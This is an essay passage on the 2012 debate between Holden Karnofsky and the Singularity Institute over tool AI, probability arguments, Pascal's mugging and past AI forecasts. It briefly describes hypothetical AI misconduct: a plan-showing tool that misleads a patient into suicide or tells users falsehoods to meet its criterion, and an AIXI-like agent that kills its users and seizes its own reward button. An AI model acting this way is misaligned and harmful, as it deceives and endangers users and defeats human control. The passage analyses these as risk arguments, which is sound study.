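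Yudkowsky thought a "tool" AI sounded safe only because the idea was stated in English rather than mathematics. A program that shows people plans has to choose which plans to show and how to explain them, and each choice needs a mathematical criterion. In an example he adapted from a forum member, the criterion is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs about what will happen. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the criterion is a good outcome instead, the program may satisfy it best by telling the user something false.

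People may also be unable to check the advice. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without a person's approval, and trading programs buy shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order. He listed AI researchers and science fiction writers who had proposed other solutions, to show that the Institute hadn't overlooked an obvious one. A commenter replied that two prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tools were the most likely path.

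Karnofsky then made his proposal more precise with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with the pursuit of reward. In simplified form, it scores a plan by

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\times R(q)$$

where q runs over all the programs that fit its observations so far, ℓ(q) is a program's length in binary digits, and R(q) is the reward that program predicts if AIXI follows the plan. Yudkowsky had said that an agent like this would kill its users and seize control of its own reward button. Karnofsky suggested that a practical version could print its best plan in readable form and answer questions about the consequences. People would adjust it until the plans looked safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after a long run of good results.

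Yudkowsky answered that nobody could print such a plan in readable form. The programs inside AIXI only predict the next signal it will receive, a 0 or a 1. One might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human would recognise, and neither comes with labels. For the same reason, nobody could give AIXI a goal about anything in the outside world, only about its own inputs. He said this problem was unsolved even for a toy universe and with unlimited computing power.

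The technical reply is strong because it shows that Karnofsky's reassuring phrase "user-friendly" hid several unsolved problems. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh could build an agent. But neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser showed that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. A person reviewing a plan may miss its flaw but may also catch it, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what human approval gains. His main conclusion was that tools would need the same specialists as agents, because someone has to see what the mathematics would do in the real world. Some members thought he had answered the wrong question, since Karnofsky wanted the Institute to investigate tools as a possibly safer approach.

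### How many things have to be true

The third objection was that the Institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. Karnofsky noted that computers already beat people at some tasks and that the list was growing steadily. He argued that the Institute's theory would matter only if there was a sudden jump to an AI that was better than people at everything. Before such an AI existed, specialised tools might change the world so much that theories from 2012 became useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

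Intelligence and friendliness might also turn out to be the same in practice. Programmers judged Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people, so a successful AI might acquire human aims during development. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

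He didn't multiply any probabilities, but it is easy to do so for the five premises. If A₁ to A₅ stand for them, the chance that all are true is

$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\,P(A_3\mid A_1A_2)\,P(A_4\mid A_1A_2A_3)\,P(A_5\mid A_1A_2A_3A_4)$$

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

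So someone who finds each premise quite convincing, at 80%, should still give the whole argument only about a 33% chance of being right. That is a useful correction for a reader who agrees with each step and ends up nearly certain of the conclusion, but a 33% chance of catastrophe would still be horrifying. At 50% per premise, the chance falls to about 3%, and the arguments of 2012 were not precise enough to settle which figure to use.

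Yudkowsky attacked this style of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how his opinion of Trump would change once Trump had passed the early stages. A candidate who has passed the first five stages is much stronger than Trump appeared to be in 2015.

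A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the Institute broadly understands AI, in which case each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and an even chance that it doesn't, in which case each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the premises tend to be true or false together, and the correct answer is

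$$\tfrac12(0.9^5)+\tfrac12(0.1^5)\approx 30\%$$

The second fault is that people dislike giving high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to start, uses the example of Trump in late March 2016, when betting markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of being nominated at the convention. A figure of 90% sounds rash to someone who has just read about overconfidence. But if nobody will go above 80% for any step, a critic can make any claim look improbable by dividing it into more steps. People who have studied the conjunction fallacy, as many on LessWrong had, may be especially easy to fool this way.

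Yudkowsky's third complaint was that such lists leave out other routes to the same result. He ended *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by saying that he had never reasoned this way and advising readers not to. The worst example he gave was a breakdown of the odds that cryonics would work, by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist. Kaufman discussed the criticism the next day in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

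The advice goes too far. The product rule is a theorem, and anyone who gives an overall probability is committed to some set of probabilities for the steps, even if they don't write them down. Yudkowsky's own warning about added details applies to the AI story, which has many. He identified ways to choose the numbers badly, so a critic who multiplies has to ask whether each step is necessary and how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened.

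In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser said that people mistakenly thought the case for AI risk required a sudden takeoff, and he gave a version without one. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them cheaply, and that these machines won't necessarily do things we like. He said people can improve the odds and should start now because the research may take a long time. He also thought the change could be abrupt even without self-improvement. If the software arrived long after the hardware, the world could go from one AI to ten billion as fast as people could copy files.

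One member thought this was an important point that the Institute had never communicated well and had now buried in a long post. Dropping the premise about rapid self-improvement strengthens the argument, but only modestly, because four other premises remain. If each premise is 80% likely, the combined probability rises from 33% to 41%. Muehlhauser's version is also less specific about the harm, since machines that do some things people dislike might cause anything from a nuisance to extinction.

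Counting routes to disaster can mislead people just as badly as counting steps. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one disaster:

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that someone who lists enough routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost anything look likely. The routes to an AI catastrophe also aren't independent. Nearly all of them require an AGI with harmful goals that people can't stop, so if one of those conditions fails, most of the routes are ruled out.

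### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. In May he wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of AI a major priority that year. In September he summarised his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), and gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

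In 2012 he was influenced most by the fact that hardly any computer scientists endorsed the Institute's arguments. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish, and he guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of them. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in AI risk, or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing it.

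The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky even more. He had skimmed the book before it came out, thought it made much the same case as MIRI but more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. But Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

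Karnofsky also had technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, programmers train a system by rewarding it when its actions succeed, and he came to think that this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely. He still didn't rule out tools, but he saw a greater risk that they would be impractical.

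The technical reasons bear directly on his second objection, while the rest are mostly evidence about experts. Learning that researchers had no secret refutation removed a reason for doubting the Institute, but it didn't show that an AGI would improve itself quickly or seek resources. His account says little about the first and third objections, so his change of mind shouldn't be cited as a withdrawal of all three. He also wrote that over the same years he had grown more impressed by effective altruists, and by speculative projects in general, and that each of these changes had encouraged the others. His conversion is therefore weaker independent support than it looks.

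Karnofsky didn't think his earlier reasoning had been confused. He had understood the arguments and discussed them at length with people who believed them, and he changed his mind only after seeing new evidence. He decided to be slower in future to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an idea was wrong. But he kept some sympathy for readers who still held his old position, and thought it quite possible that his new views were at least as flawed.

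## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some supporters of the Singularity Institute thought it hardly mattered whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 33% or 3%. They argued that even a minute chance of preventing human extinction was worth more than anything else a donor could buy. Their argument used expected value, the standard way to compare uncertain choices. It multiplies the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

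$$EV=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

### Shut up and multiply

In his 2008 essay "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. Many people prefer the certain option, but the gamble saves 450 lives on average, so he thought they should take it. His slogan was "shut up and multiply", meaning that when lives are at stake, people should do the arithmetic and follow the result even if another choice feels better.

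He distrusted feelings here because of scope insensitivity, which led people to offer about as much to save 2,000 oil-soaked birds as to save 200,000. He gave two more examples in an interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez (2011), published in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*. Residents of four US states would pay only 22% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. In another study, people gave more when a sum of money would save one child than when the same sum would save eight.

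These findings are good evidence that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved, but they don't show that multiplying a probability by the stakes gives a better answer when one of those numbers is a guess.

### The size of the future

If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the number at 10^16 or more even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives on average. If this cost $1 million, a very good health charity that saves a life for $1,000 could save 1,000 people with the same money, so the extinction project looks 100,000 times better.

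Baez wanted to work on the environment, and Yudkowsky advised him against it. He said that even a large chance of saving more species could hardly compete with "tiny probabilities" of securing a good future for intelligent life. He also pointed out that millions of people already worked on the environment and almost nobody worked on the risks he had in mind, so one more person would achieve more by working on those risks.

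The comparison depends heavily on counting people who don't exist yet. In a discussion under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, fewer than a generous donor could save by giving to an ordinary health charity.

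### The stranger's offer

Yudkowsky had already found a case where multiplying seemed to give an absurd answer. In *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused, using magic powers from outside our simulated universe. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

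The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't make the story improbable enough to offset the number of deaths. Suppose the shortest program that describes the story is 1,000 binary digits long. The story's prior probability is then 2^-1000, or about one in 10^301. Dividing 3^^^^3 by 10^301 barely changes it, so the expected number of deaths is still enormous. The stranger can also name a much bigger number while barely lowering the story's probability, because a very short program can produce that number.

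Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay. He was more worried about an AI programmed to follow the arithmetic, since a remote possibility of this kind could outweigh everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the problem with smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that an infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. Pascal gives odds of one in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days:

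$$\frac{1}{10^{16}}\times 10^{18}-1=99$$

Pascal has come to doubt infinite values, but the mugger says his powers are finite. Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky later complained that these numbers were too small. He was willing to give a stranger's magic powers a probability below one in 10^18, low enough to justify refusing Bostrom's mugger. His own problem arises when the possible payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If the most likely story adds 10 to the expected value, the next adds 1,000 and the one after that adds a million, the sum never converges, so there is no expected value to compare with five dollars.

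### What each solution gives up

Several readers thought the possibilities would cancel out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets the money. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to cancel exactly. The stranger's threat to kill them if he isn't paid makes that outcome at least slightly more likely than the reverse. Even a slight difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, would outweigh the money.

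Another solution is to deny that value grows in proportion to the number of people. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility, his measure of how good an outcome is, has no upper limit. If it had one, a large enough promise would stop adding much, and a small probability could cancel it. For example, the value of n good lives might be

$$U(n)=1-\frac{1}{n^2}$$

which rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. A forum member pointed out an ugly consequence. Ten good lives for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 good lives is worth only 0.9, so this rule would sacrifice nearly everybody to make sure that ten people survive. A formula that levels off later avoids this example, but the same problem comes back with larger numbers. With n/(n + 10^10), a trillion lives for certain are worth 0.99 and again beat a 90% chance of any larger number.

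People can also ignore very small probabilities, which means giving up the rule that every outcome counts in proportion to its probability. This is probably what most people do with the mugger. But suppose someone ignores all risks below one in a million, and each car journey carries a one in five million risk of death. They would never wear a seat belt, though their chance of dying over 50,000 journeys would be about 1%. They can avoid this by considering all the journeys together, but then their decision depends on how they group their choices, and ignoring small risks gives them no way to choose a grouping.

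In October 2007 Robin Hanson suggested changing the probability instead. If the fate of N people depends on one person, then almost everyone involved is one of the N and hardly anyone is the person who decides. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore give yourself only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. This "leverage penalty" cancels the size of the promise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\times N=1$$

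Under Hanson's proposal, a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger N. The proposal drops the assumption that a story's prior probability depends only on its complexity.

### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky examined Hanson's idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), named after the Harry Potter word for a person without magic. This time the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. When his victim refuses, the stranger tears open the sky in blue fire. The victim still refuses, because a brain malfunction is always a more likely explanation for what he sees. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, he would need about 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than his senses could take in during his lifetime.

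The same rule would interfere with ordinary science. Suppose a colleague discovers simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, but the equations also imply that our descendants could one day create a googolplex of people. People alive today would then have influence over all of them, so the rule would require the victim to reject the equations however well they fit.

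Yudkowsky then noticed that the victim could pay without believing the stranger. If a hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the story is true, seeing one raises the story's probability from 1/N to 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars would then save a billion lives on average. The victim's behavior depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise, which seems right. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about someone paying for a benefit they were practically certain didn't exist.

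He said that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening. He admitted that this broke the rules of Bayesian updating, but thought it excusable in a mind with limited computing power. The imaginary mugger asked him to raise the probability in advance, since he could foresee being convinced, but he refused to do so for evidence he had only imagined.

He tentatively concluded that an AI should penalise a story both for its complexity and for the leverage it gives, though he still called the problem "wide-open". The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself, because each of infinitely many stories would still add about 1 to the total.

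The penalty doesn't rule out work to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky supposed that the future might contain 10^80 centuries of life and that about 10^11 humans had lived so far. He put the prior chance of being one of the few who could affect that whole future at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he thought people easily get this by seeing that they live on Earth before any of that future has happened. They would still need separate reasons to think that a particular project would help.

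### A paradox for every theory

Philosophers have since proved that no solution is free of cost. In a paper that first circulated in 2021, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagined a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to pay out, and then swap again as often as she likes. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with a chance of winning of

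$$0.999^{50{,}000}\approx 2\times10^{-22}$$

She has traded a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade and the final result. A theory that forbids one of the trades is timid, because it rejects a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

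Some philosophers accept recklessness. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that the alternatives are even harder to believe. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* instead defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. On this view nobody should believe the odds printed on the later tickets. The post concedes two difficulties that also appear in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the sky: such confidence wouldn't prevent every long-shot gamble, and strong evidence for an enormous payoff would bring the problem back.

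### Shrinking rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky objected to donors trusting rough calculations. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for weak evidence in its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By its formula, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

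Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities in the same way. They should start with a prior for how much good an action usually does, and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ₀, and the estimate x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the best combined estimate is

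$$\frac{\mu/\sigma_0^2+x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\sigma^2}$$

This is an average that gives more weight to the more precise figure. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, it simplifies to x/(1 + σ²). An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if its error is 1, and 10/101, or about 0.1, if its error is 10.

Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. If someone claims that an action has value X, and the claim is so rough that the error is also X, the result is

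$$\frac{X}{1+X^2}\approx\frac{1}{X}$$

For any X above 1, a bigger promise is therefore worth *less*. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common precaution of assuming a 99.99% chance that the calculation is worthless. That leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, which a mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

### Where the prior comes from

This argument depends on the prior. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution fitted the mugger's case. A normal distribution makes very large values almost impossible, so by choosing one Karnofsky had largely assumed his conclusion. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value is normal, which makes extreme values more likely. Suppose actions typically differ by a factor of ten, and someone claims that one is ten billion times better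 than average, give or take another factor of ten. On the log scale, that is again an estimate of 10 with an error of 1. The adjustment shrinks it to 5, which still means 100,000 times better than average.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' costs matters. He started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease could save a life for about $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost by a factor of 10, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. He thought the first figure was close to the view of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to effective charities, and the second to GiveWell's.

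Karnofsky also posted the essay on LessWrong, as *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. Yudkowsky objected there that the prior and the estimate in the examples could hardly both be right. With a prior centred on 0 and an error of 1, the chance of an estimate as high as 10 is less than one in a trillion. Someone who gets one should wonder what has gone wrong rather than settle on 5. Another member replied that the figures were only meant to illustrate the formula. They were, but Yudkowsky's point still applies to real cases, where a surprising estimate can be a reason to change the prior.

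Karnofsky didn't think people could write down the right prior for charities. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and he recommended looking for several independent arguments for the same conclusion. Amodei went further in the comments, comparing expected value calculations for complicated causes to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Another commenter answered that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often misses such differences, which was why Yudkowsky had told people to multiply.

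Some adjustment is still necessary. Suppose ten charities are equally good and a donor's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The charity that looks best will on average look 1.5 too good, because the donor picked the highest estimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that Bayesian adjustment doesn't solve the problem in practice, since a donor who can't estimate a charity's value is unlikely to know the correct prior either. Karnofsky's formula gives donors a good reason to distrust rough estimates, but they can't use it to work out how much to distrust a particular one.

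### "Even a tiny chance"

The leading figures at the Singularity Institute, including Michael Vassar, its president until early 2012, rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. In his reply to Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had told colleagues "over and over" to stop using it, and that anyone who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact shouldn't bother. He disliked it partly because it ends discussion, since evidence against a claim no longer matters if any probability is high enough.

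They thought the risk was large. In an online exchange in 2011, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly designed AI wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". He added that if someone could show the odds were below 1%, people should work on other neglected dangers first. He had complained in 2009 that people hear about an enormous payoff and assume the probability must be tiny. As *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy* summarises his point, the size of the prize isn't the flaw in Pascal's wager.

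Supporters used the argument anyway. Karnofsky reported in 2011 that many people had told him that "any imaginable probability of success" made charities working to prevent extinction the best ones. A year later he called the argument common among the Institute's supporters, but noted that the Institute's most prominent people disagreed with it. In the 2010 discussion at GiveWell, one commenter cited "shut up and multiply" and wrote that donors needn't be confident that a charity reduces the risk, as long as they expect a non-negligible reduction. This claim is more careful, but it could easily turn into the cruder one.

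In 2013 Yudkowsky asked who these people were, and said that a large majority of LessWrong's members would refuse to pay the mugger. He was probably right about the mugger. But in his interview with Baez, three months before he publicly rebuked his colleagues, he had weighed "tiny probabilities" of saving the future against other causes. The reader surveys don't show how many donors relied on the argument, and Karnofsky mostly heard from people who wanted to change his mind.

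Part of the disagreement came from people confusing two probabilities. AI might be very likely to cause a catastrophe while a given donation has almost no chance of preventing it. One member told Yudkowsky that he thought the Institute's chance of success was small and asked whether he should still support it. Yudkowsky advised him to look for another group with a better chance, or else back the most competent people he could find.

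Beckstead argued that a small chance of making the difference isn't a mugging. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be worthwhile because so much depends on the result. Karnofsky answered that small probabilities didn't bother him if they were well founded, and that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths. He used "mugging" to mean a story so poorly supported that he couldn't say how improbable it was. Political scientists can estimate a voter's chance from past elections and polls, but nobody had comparable data for estimating the Institute's chance of making the difference.

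Beckstead thought people could at least name a minimum probability, such as one in a million. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes the reasoning behind such minimums, which is that any model might be wrong, so nobody should give a debatable claim a probability below about one in a million. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes similar reasoning because people can always invent more claims with enormous stakes. If 100 million stories are incompatible with one another, at most one can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A minimum of one in a million for each would make them add up to 100. Yudkowsky had used the same argument against his imaginary mugger.

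Thorstad has also questioned how much is gained by reducing extinction risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of one century. The expected gain reaches billions of years only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could bring this about, so his views of both the danger and the value of the future depended on the same predictions about AI.

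## How the predictions about AI turned out

When Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute argued in 2012, nobody had an AI that could settle the dispute. Some of the community's predictions can now be checked. As of December 2026, several of the dates it predicted have passed, and companies have built systems that do a wide range of mental work, though none can yet do everything people can.

### Dates from Yudkowsky and his readers

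Yudkowsky's first dated forecast of disaster concerned nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. The nanotechnology he feared still doesn't exist. Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that, as he understands it, this fear was a large part of why the Institute was founded, and that the Institute at first planned to build a superintelligent AI in time to protect people.

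Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for building an AI that would surpass humans and said he would prefer 2005. He presented the target as a deadline for beating nanotechnology rather than a prediction, and wrote that it was "not the most likely date". In 2001 he did forecast that the Singularity Institute's small team would build such an AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". That was wrong, and so was his 90% estimate for the years 2005 to 2025, which he later called gibberish. If AGI arrives in the next few years, though, the 90% estimate will have missed by much less than his embarrassment suggests.

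Yudkowsky's plan was to start an AI industry, because he thought no single project had the resources to write a mind. The industry's first products would help programmers find bugs and make software cheaper to write, and the profits would encourage companies to build better AI. Programming did become one of the first big uses of AI, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. But after founding the Institute in July 2000, he added a note that an industry might be unnecessary because a private team could do the job with fewer resources. He also rejected the idea that AI would come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which roughly describes how companies eventually built it.

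LessWrong's readers expected the Singularity much later than the forum's founder did. The median respondent in the 2011 survey put it in 2080, although the most committed members expected it sooner. If the shorter forecasts that are now common prove right, most readers guessed decades too late, and the founder guessed too early.

By 2012 the Institute was careful about dates. Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Yudkowsky had given a good reason for caution the year before, when he said that nobody understood how to build a mind, so nobody could tell how hard it would be once they did. He contrasted this with building a star, which people know would be hard because they know how much hydrogen they would have to collect.

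### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The Institute also commissioned two researchers to collect past predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the predictions. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

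Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that comes from insight. They wrote that managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

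Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about 20 years away is convenient for a researcher because it makes the work sound important and won't be proved wrong soon.

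Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. They advised everyone to be much less certain about dates, and Armstrong repeated the advice in a talk at one of the Institute's events.

The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Another column showed how each person had reached their predicted date, and 62 of its entries read "expert authority". This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that someone else had relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts, so some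 people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of work the predictors did. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had also removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions.

| | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI over 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
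|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

*The percentages are Armstrong's and the medians are from AI Impacts. Only six futurists and six "others" had made predictions since 2000.*

Predictions still clustered around 20 years ahead, but the groups differed. The cluster was strongest among futurists and people trying to build AGI, who presumably chose that work partly because they thought it could succeed soon. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also shows that people who volunteer a public prediction tend to name a date about ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey, perhaps because those who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to volunteer one.

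Armstrong and Sotala gave sound advice despite one mistaken finding. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known cases, including Omohundro's argument about the goals of advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala had been especially critical of people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power without showing that AI would need no new insights. But computing power proved more important than that criticism implied, and Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 no longer looks rash.

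The median date in their collection was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts removed the bad entries. That may prove to be a very good guess, but the individual dates were spread over more than a century, so the median wouldn't have helped anyone in 2012 decide which forecaster to believe.

Forecasters still change their minds quickly. "Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027" reports that one forecaster's median arrival date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November 2025. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028.

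### "A brain in a box in a basement"

Yudkowsky was more specific about how AI would arrive than about when. In June 2011 he debated Hanson in person, continuing their 2008 argument, and *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records his scenario. In it, a programming team much like those of the day would find some deep insights, combine them with published research, then go down to its basement and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Garfinkel dates it to 2008, an easy mistake because both debates are in the same e-book.

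In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He imagined the first working AI running on a two-gigahertz processor, about as fast as the one in his laptop, and didn't think adding people or computers would solve the problem. His main reason was that the brain seemed fairly simple. The human genome can hold only a limited amount of design, and he thought the brain was less complicated than Windows Vista.

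The AI systems of 2026 were developed very differently. They are large neural networks that learn to predict human writing by adjusting enormous numbers of weights. Companies then train them further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Nobody writes the systems' goals or knowledge in code, and the training requires data centers that only rich organisations can afford.

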